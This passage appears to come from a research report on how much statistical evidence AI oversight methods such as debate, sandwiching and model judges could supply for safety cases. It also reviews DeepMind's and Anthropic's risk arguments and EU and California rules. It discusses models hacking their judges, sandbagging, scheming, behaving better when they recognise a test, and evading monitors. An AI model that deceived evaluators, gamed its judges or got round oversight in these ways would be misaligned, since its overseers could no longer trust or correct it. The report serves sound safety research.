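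*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer updates prior beliefs about the failure rate. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably last a million hours, the observer must have believed it almost as strongly beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, the observer must start with a 46% belief that the program will last that long.

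Fixing each failure and continuing to test doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers who retrain a judge whenever they find an error it missed should expect similar diminishing returns.

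After a system fails a test and is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count, according to earlier work cited by Salako and Muhammad (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In one example, an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 tasks correctly needs 4,602 tests if there are no failures, and 9,229 if there is one.

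Model judges are fast, which gives AI oversight one advantage over flight control. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate extremely high reliability in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. But somebody also has to know the right answers, and the research questions in the debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues would each take a person days to answer. Even if an expert could mark each answer in a single day, marking 2,995 of them would take about 12 working years.

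The system also has to stay the same during testing. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. The agent in the debate-based sketch gets an update every few decisions, so no single version would exist long enough for thousands of trials. The developer would have to argue that the updates do not raise the error rate, and the experiments on judge hacking give reason to doubt that.

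### Adding prior knowledge

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few experts can justify so much detail. In the conservative method, experts instead make one or two statements they can defend, and the analysis uses the prior least favourable to the claim among those that fit the statements.

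Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose a developer has confidence θ, before any testing, that the error rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a weaker limit p. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest of the probability just above p, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n trials without an error, confidence in the claim is at least

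θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table shows how many error-free trials a developer would need for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, given a goal of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

A strong prior reduces the testing required to less than a third of the 2,995 trials in the standard calculation, while a weak one increases it because a sceptic needs more evidence. In the standard calculation, 95% confidence means that a system that doesn't meet the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this system meets the limit.

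The saving depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence such as formal checks on a car's simpler safety systems and the record of similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for using such a record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion at the start, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. For an oversight method, each success would be a comparable system already shown to meet the 1-in-10,000 goal, and no company has documented one.

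A prior that looks neutral can also influence the conclusion more than the data do. Salako and Muhammad's example figure of 4,602 tests is based on a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and used the worst prior consistent with those probabilities. The number of tests needed rose to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where they drew the ranges. For similar claims about longer runs of tasks, it reached 51,882.

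Even a small doubt about a failure rate can account for most of the risk in a larger calculation. Bishop and colleagues examine whether an expert who is 99% confident in a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 can safely treat the rate as below 1 in 1,000. The expert can't do so without knowing something about the remaining 1%, because the system might always fail in that case. The chance of failure on the next task could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a safety case that puts the probability of catastrophe at no more than 0.1%. If there is a 1% chance that the whole argument is wrong, the developer also needs some reason to think catastrophe would be unlikely even then.

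### Answers that are not independent

Questions in oversight experiments often come in groups, such as several questions about one story or many people judging the same debate. If a judge misunderstands the story, it may get all of those questions wrong, so ten answers about one story are worth less than ten answers about ten stories. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

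where m is the number of answers in each group and r is the correlation between answers in the same group. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Carro and colleagues used only ten general topics. The next table shows what 507 error-free judgements would establish if spread evenly over ten topics. The bounds are approximate because the design effect was not developed for such rare events.

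| Correlation within a topic | Effective number of judgements | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 507 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 145 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 46 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The actual correlation may have been small. In the experiment on related questions, the interval of 49% to 67% already accounted for grouping by topic. The ordinary formula gives 48% to 69%, so grouping made no visible difference there. But ten topics are too few to measure the effect well. The 75,000 language model verdicts also came from these ten topics, divided into 100 pairs of statements, so another 75,000 verdicts on those statements would provide very little evidence about an eleventh topic.

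If a test finds no errors, it can't be used to estimate the correlation between its results, because they are all the same. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what a cautious assessor should conclude in that situation. If the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, their worst-case confidence in the system rises as tests without a failure accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero.

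A very long run of successes can come from a reliable system, but also from a test that an unreliable system can't fail. For instance, the questions may all be easy, or the answer key may be wrong. An assessor who has not ruled out these explanations should find them more plausible as the run gets longer. A developer with thousands of successes on similar questions should next look for different questions and check the answer key.

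### Choosing the best of many methods

Researchers who try many methods and report the best one will usually overstate how good it is. If 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 75% and each is tested on its own 200 questions, the best will score nearly 81% on average, by luck. The inflation is smaller if all 20 are tested on the same questions, because an easy or hard set shifts all their scores together.

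Significance tests have the same weakness. If none of the 20 methods has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will produce a p-value below .05. Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The correction mattered in their group discussion experiment, where accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after people read the debate, but the corrected p-value was .118.

This problem also affects assurance bounds. Suppose each of the 20 methods misses exactly 1% of errors, and the developer tests each on 299 wrong answers. Any one method has a 5% chance of catching them all, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A developer who then cited that method's perfect record as 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1% would greatly overstate the confidence. To correct for testing 20 methods, the developer would need to test each on about 597 wrong answers. Choosing a method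 first and then testing it once on 299 new wrong answers would take much less testing.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal methods turn a judge's scores into a stated error rate without assuming the scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose a judge gives each answer a suspicion score, and the developer has 999 answers known to be wrong. The developer finds the tenth-lowest score among them and sends every future answer with that score or higher to a human expert. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It escapes review only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so on average 1% of wrong answers escape.

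The important assumption is "equally likely", which statisticians call exchangeability. It means that test cases and deployment cases could trade places without changing any of the probabilities. The assumption fails if the deployed system gets harder tasks, or if training has taught the system to make mistakes that don't look suspicious to the judge. The guarantee is also an average over all wrong answers, so one rare but serious type of error could go undetected every time.

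Conformal methods still need data. With n known wrong answers, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1 in n + 1. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 9,999 known wrong answers, and the threshold for expert review would then be the lowest suspicion score among them. If the judge scored even one of those answers as not at all suspicious, experts would have to review nearly everything.

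Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid exchangeability by adjusting the system during use. Several weak overseers score each action that an agent might take. The agent's preferred action incurs a penalty if its scores differ a lot from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. The size of the penalty depends on a caution level λ, which changes after every action:

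new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the developer will accept, and η sets the size of each step. Adding up the changes over T actions and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT).

If enough caution always prevents losses, λ can't rise forever, so the last term can't stay above zero as T grows. The average loss therefore ends up at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. In Overman and Bayati's tests on programming tasks and a set of games, violation rates were close to their targets.

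This guarantee is hard to apply to scalable oversight because somebody has to observe the losses. If an error goes unnoticed, the formula counts it as a success and makes the system slightly less cautious. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover undetected errors, which are mostly what a safety case about oversight concerns. It also limits only a long-run average, so it suits low-stakes uses better than decisions where one failure would be a disaster.

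### Several checks on the same work

If one check misses too many errors, a developer might add more checks. Three checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, but only if they fail independently. If all three miss the same 5% of errors, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, or 50 times higher than 0.1%, and a fourth check with the same blind spot wouldn't bring it below 5%.

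Checks can fail together even if nobody copied anything from anybody else. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some cases are harder than others, so a failure by one check suggests a difficult case on which the next is also likely to fail. Suppose nine errors in ten are easy and each check misses 2% of them, while one in ten is hard and each check misses 82%. Every check then misses 10% overall. All three miss the same error 5.5% of the time, almost entirely on the hard cases. For two checks that are equally good on every type of case, the rule is

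chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases.

The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to find.

Software engineers tested this idea in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a vote among the results. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say there is nonetheless clear evidence that using several versions gives some gain in reliability over a single version.

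Independence is also almost impossible to confirm when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, at once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

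Language model judges also call for caution, because the experiments on judge hacking showed that judges from different model families can make the same mistakes, though the overlap varies. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing a panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, because they gave about half the copies a false belief. The judges were right only about half the time, and voting doesn't improve such judges even if they are independent.

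When panels of three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus through discussion, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Accuracy fell from 93% to 82% in panels where most judges started with a true belief. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Because discussion can change judges' verdicts, a developer who wants to count those verdicts as separate evidence should record them before the judges talk.

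Random selection is a more reliable source of independence. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the repeated debates rely on random spot checks, so the judges don't have to have different weaknesses. People must still recognise a false subclaim when they see it, and repeating the debate won't help if they all make the same mistake about it.

### Several arguments for the same claim

A safety case can also support one claim with separate arguments, which engineers call legs. Bishop and colleagues note that a British defence standard from 1996 recommended arguments with two different legs but didn't specify how much confidence the second leg added. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1% if they are independent. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. If their relationship is unknown, it could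 be as high as 10%.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a program with both a good development record and a long test without failures. They concluded that an assessor should be more confident than with either alone, but not much more. Each piece of evidence is too weak to support an extreme claim.

Sandwiching and debate studies both need questions with known answers, so both could mislead if a model behaves differently when nobody can check its work. An argument that the system can't send anything out because it has no outside connection doesn't depend on such questions. It would therefore add more confidence than a third study of this kind, even if it were no stronger by itself.

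### What a realistic study could support

A study with several hundred labelled answers can show at 95% confidence, and often at 99%, that a critic reduces one judge's miss rate on one kind of task. If the judge catches all of 299 known wrong answers from many different sources, the study can show at 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. A test of this size is practical in programming and mathematics. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about ten times as many wrong answers, which is realistic only where computers can do the marking. Directly testing for a rate below 1 in 10,000 is infeasible for most work that experts have to mark.

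In the critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the best judge still accepted 22% of wrong answers. Testing more questions would give a more precise estimate of that error rate but would not reduce it, so sample size is not the main obstacle at the moment.

Dividing a claim into parts can greatly reduce the testing needed. Testing the whole arrangement directly against the earlier limit of one serious undetected error in 10,000 tasks would take 29,956 tasks without such an error. The developer could instead show that the system makes a serious error in at most 1 task in 100, and that the judge misses at most 1 in 100 of those errors. Each part takes 368 trials without a failure at 97.5% confidence, so 736 trials in total give at least 95% confidence in both together.

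This calculation holds even if the system and the judge don't fail independently, because the second part measures the judge on the kinds of errors the system makes. But developers will rarely have 368 serious errors from the real system, so they would probably have to plant some. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well the judge catches real errors. To be likely to pass, the system must also have a true error rate well below its limit, since a system whose true rate is one serious error per 100 tasks would have only a 2.5% chance.

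Tolerating more errors further reduces the number of trials needed. In the earlier example of an agent that can waste computing time, an error rate of 0.1% costs up to £1 million and takes 2,995 trials to establish. A company that could afford to lose £10 million could accept an error rate of 1% and run only 299 trials. It could not accept that higher rate if a single error might release the model's weights.

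Bishop and colleagues describe how the original safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain required its shutdown software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Later testing supported the weaker claim with high confidence. An AI developer could similarly accept a less reliable judge by adding a barrier such as an offline data centre, as long as an error that misleads the judge would not also help the system get past the barrier.

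## How independent reviewers and regulators treat such evidence

No AI company appears to have published a safety case that rests on oversight experiments, so no outsider has reviewed one. But reviewers have examined safety arguments based on other kinds of laboratory tests, and regulators have begun to write down what they expect of such tests. Most of what they ask for would also apply to results from debate or sandwiching experiments.

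### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The fullest review so far is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the argument, a misaligned model could do so only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, or some understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind tested for each and concluded that the model did not have the capabilities this would require.

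Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They relied on public documents, except that DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end. They followed Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so its favourable assessment of the method isn't independent, but anyone can check the findings against the published case.

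The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid groupthink. They then checked its scope and logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

Some of the gaps were in the claim itself. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case, and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. To assess the claim, the reviewers defined the term themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the tools, memory and software around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom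 run Search, Android and Maps.

The premises also had gaps. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found only a short analogy supporting this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that one bad change to a privileged system can do severe harm without any stealth.

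The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. The reviewers tried the kind of formal weighing that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. This led them to consider the evidence from more angles, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

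The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. If it was research, the missing hazard analysis is a smaller fault. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument, and they think the gaps reflect the state of the field.

### Which findings would carry over

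The objection about undefined harm would apply fully to a case that cites oversight experiments. A judge's miss rate measures how often the judge errs, and someone has to define which errors are serious before anyone can compare the rate with a limit.

The objection about the system description would be stronger, because the developer has to describe the judge as well as the model, including how long the judge has for each task, what it can look up and what instructions it gets. In the critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, simpler instructions for the judge halved the gain from debate, so a safety case that omitted the instructions would omit a factor that accounted for half the gain.

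The objection to the stealth premise would no longer apply, since a developer who relies on oversight doesn't have to claim that the model is incapable of harm, only that the supervision works. In their second counter-case, however, the reviewers attack DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees, copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, and together they may produce more than people can realistically review. Human overseers also get tired of alerts and defer to machines. Some experiments with human judges have measured deference, but such experiments provide much less evidence about fatigue, because participants typically took their questions one at a time and had a clear reason to concentrate. A company would need different data on how well an overseer handles the 300th alert of the day.

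Barrett and colleagues also wanted to know when the case would expire. The case depends on the model lacking situational awareness, but DeepMind's engineers are working to add that ability because it makes a product more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. An oversight case could last longer because it is meant to hold for capable models, but it would still need an expiry condition, such as the error rate at which the judge can no longer oversee the model reliably.

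### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The review most relevant to oversight is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October. Barnes described obfuscated arguments in 2020. The three reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

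Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

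The doubt about detection matters most for laboratory evidence, because a clean result means little if the assessment could easily miss problems. METR raised a similar problem in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The same doubt applies to a debate experiment with known answers if the debaters can tell that somebody holds the answer key.

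In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff about what the model could do. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

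METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons not in Anthropic's report. METR's own tests had since indicated that the model could not do the work in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating any of them. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR's agreement offers some reassurance that the model wasn't dangerous, but an assurer who wants to know whether the developer had shown it to be safe should treat the May review as a failure, because the supporting evidence came from elsewhere. A safety case that cited a weak oversight result could get the same mixed reception. Reviewers might accept its conclusion because the model wasn't capable of much harm, and the developer might then mistake this for approval of the oversight method.

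Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason to consider risk low as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting that threshold doesn't settle the question about misalignment, because speeding up research doesn't require an ability to deceive people. But it suggests that developers will soon have to depend more on evidence about supervision and less on what their models can't do.

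### What developers cite

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two others are that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably contain the harm from some kinds of misalignment if they occurred. In support, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the specific training its models received, an alignment assessment, and its monitoring of internal use.

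None of the claims mentions sandwiching, weak-to-strong training or debate. A search of risk reports, system cards and safety frameworks found no such results cited as evidence that a particular model is safe. The search covered the argument of the DeepMind case as its reviewers set it out, the claims and section headings of Anthropic's August report, and METR's published findings. It did not cover the full text of every system card, which can be very long, so one of them may cite an oversight result in passing.

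Developers do discuss the research elsewhere. Google DeepMind's strategy paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, treats debate as one way to supervise models that people can't check unaided. The paper sets out a research plan, which needs much less evidence than a claim about a model already in use.

One likely reason for the absence is that no leading company is known to train its products with debate or a similar protocol, so the results would describe a method the company did not use. The results are also weak evidence for a safety claim, and a company that can still argue that its models are too limited to be dangerous has little reason to cite them.

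Results of this kind would fit in some places in Anthropic's argument. The left column of the table lists paraphrased claims from the August report, and the right column lists a suggested measurement relevant to each.

| Claim | Oversight measurement that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have made them misaligned everywhere without anyone noticing | The share of wrong answers that the training judge accepted, measured at several points in the same training run |
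| The alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely | How often the assessors find the fault in models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned |
| Anthropic would probably contain harm from internal use | The monitors' miss rate on planted sabotage, with the serious cases counted separately |
| Anthropic would probably contain harm from diffuse sandbagging | How often reviewers notice research that is slightly worse than the model could have produced |

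Diffuse sandbagging, in which a model underperforms a little across many tasks, is the hardest of these to measure because no single piece of work has to contain an obvious error, and experts may disagree about how good the work should have been. It is also close to the danger that Buhl and colleagues' debate-based safety case addresses, so a working oversight method would probably add the most here.

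Anthropic also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by its own model, Claude. Judging how much this review is worth requires knowing how often Claude notices flaws in safety arguments, particularly arguments about models like itself. Safety experts could partly measure this with a sandwiching experiment, in which they plant flaws in sample arguments and count how many Claude, or a non-expert helped by Claude, finds.

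### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, or risks on the scale of a whole society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess several risks, including loss of control.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such companies. The company has to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. The Code asks for much of what a safety case contains, including the expiry condition that reviewers found missing from DeepMind's, though it doesn't call the report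 a safety case.

The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound within the test. Signatories can support it with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, close reading of the model's outputs, and steps to keep test data out of training. Internal validity would be hard to show for the performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 that Claude agents reached, because the agents could check their predictions against the test set without limit.

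External validity means that the result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A company might support it by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. For a debate experiment, this would mean listing differences in the debaters, judge, tasks and incentives. The documentation alone wouldn't show that the result holds in real use, but the AI Office could use it to decide where to look for problems.

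When an evaluation concerns a safety measure, such as an oversight method, the company must also examine whether the measure works as planned, whether anyone could get around it, and how its effectiveness might change. An accuracy score on a fixed set of answers addresses only the first question. The other two require evidence like the judge-hacking experiments, in which a judge's miss rate tripled while a model trained against it.

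Signatories must also try to draw out the model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming. They generally have to involve qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and can't find any.

These testing standards are demanding, but they don't set a maximum error rate. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must define risk tiers at least partly by what the model can do. A company could therefore meet every requirement for rigour with a study showing that a critic cuts a judge's miss rate from 60% to 33%, but it would still have to explain why missing a third of wrong answers is acceptable.

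### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and uses outside evaluators. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

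The statute counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. Companies send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

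SB 53 has no equivalent of the European definitions of validity, so a developer could describe a debate experiment in its framework without showing that the result applies to its own model. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company might be taking a legal risk if it wrote that debate keeps its models under human control when its only evidence was a ten-point gain in a judge's accuracy on exam questions. A narrow and accurate description of the same experiment would be safe and more informative.

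Much about how California's law will work is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still regarded several choices as important, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They say that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which government bodies can't do much to check companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so other states may follow California's choices.

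How much detail regulators demand will affect what companies commit to. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, complained that alongside its main safety policy, Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If companies put their legal commitments in one document and their fuller safety arguments in another, an oversight result could appear in the second without becoming part of anything a regulator enforces.

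### The dispute over safety cases

Safety engineers, AI forecasters and evaluators disagree about whether AI companies should write safety cases. The engineers, Feakins and colleagues, want companies to write them properly. They point out that AI researchers justify the format by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This reasoning works only if AI companies adopt the techniques that produced that record as well as the name.

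They give examples where that hasn't happened. In one published template for AI systems, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Some researchers have proposed separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, which would make it harder to see how a decision at one stage affects the next. The same researchers imply that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues suspect that who runs a system, and how, matters more as the system becomes more capable.

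Of these faults, the missing argument is the most relevant to oversight research, since using an accuracy score alone to support a safety claim would repeat it. The advice to assure a system throughout its life is harder to follow. Aircraft engineers can usually explain how a design change lowers the chance of a failure, but AI developers often can't say how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour until they have tested it. This is one reason their safety cases rely so heavily on testing.

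Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks better technique wouldn't be enough. Westover argues against requiring companies to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and to halt development if the auditors are not convinced. The central objection is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". Westover argues that auditors would then have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

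Westover and the people who work on debate have similar views of the current evidence. Buhl and colleagues don't yet consider their own debate-based argument strong. Westover's prediction about auditors is less certain. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence repeatedly and bluntly, which doesn't look like capture, but it also agreed with the company's conclusion in its May, October and November reviews. Under the policy Westover describes, much would depend on whether auditors had to be convinced by the company's argument or only of its conclusion. Opus 4.6 met the second standard but would probably have failed the first on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

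Westover has other objections that no oversight result could resolve. A company can have its research stolen even if it never deploys a dangerous model. Waiting for a safety case to fail before stopping is also risky, because stopping may be harder than expected. Westover would prefer immediate limits, such as a six-month delay before companies use new models for AI research, while people develop a proper science of risk assessment.

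Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Competitors could then try each other's methods, scientists outside the companies could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

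METR's experience six weeks later illustrates the difficulty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists would most want to judge these interpretations for themselves, but they can't see the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

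Published oversight experiments do much better by Cotra's standard. Researchers have described their tasks, judges and scores openly enough for outsiders to find faults, and the work has improved as a result. For example, a reader's objection to a scoring method led Elasky and colleagues to test their debate results with a fairer measure. The figure that a safety case needs most is how often the judge missed errors while the deployed model was in training. That figure, however, would come from inside a company, which might well want to redact it because it would reveal a good deal about how the company trains its models.

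Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and keep their safety commitments to governments. They also accept that many questions about method are still open.

Another argument for safety cases is that writing one exposes what is missing. The debate-based sketch has gaps where evidence should be, and anyone planning research can see which ones to fill. Barrett and colleagues found that even a small team with little help from the developer could identify problems that changed what DeepMind's conclusion meant, because DeepMind had published its premises. If DeepMind had published only a table of test results and a general assurance of safety, the team would have had much less to criticise.

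Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, depending on when the developer writes the case. A developer who writes it early and lists the results that would invalidate it has a research plan. Writing it in the week before release creates an incentive to find results that support a decision already made, and a gain in debate accuracy would be an easy one to pick.

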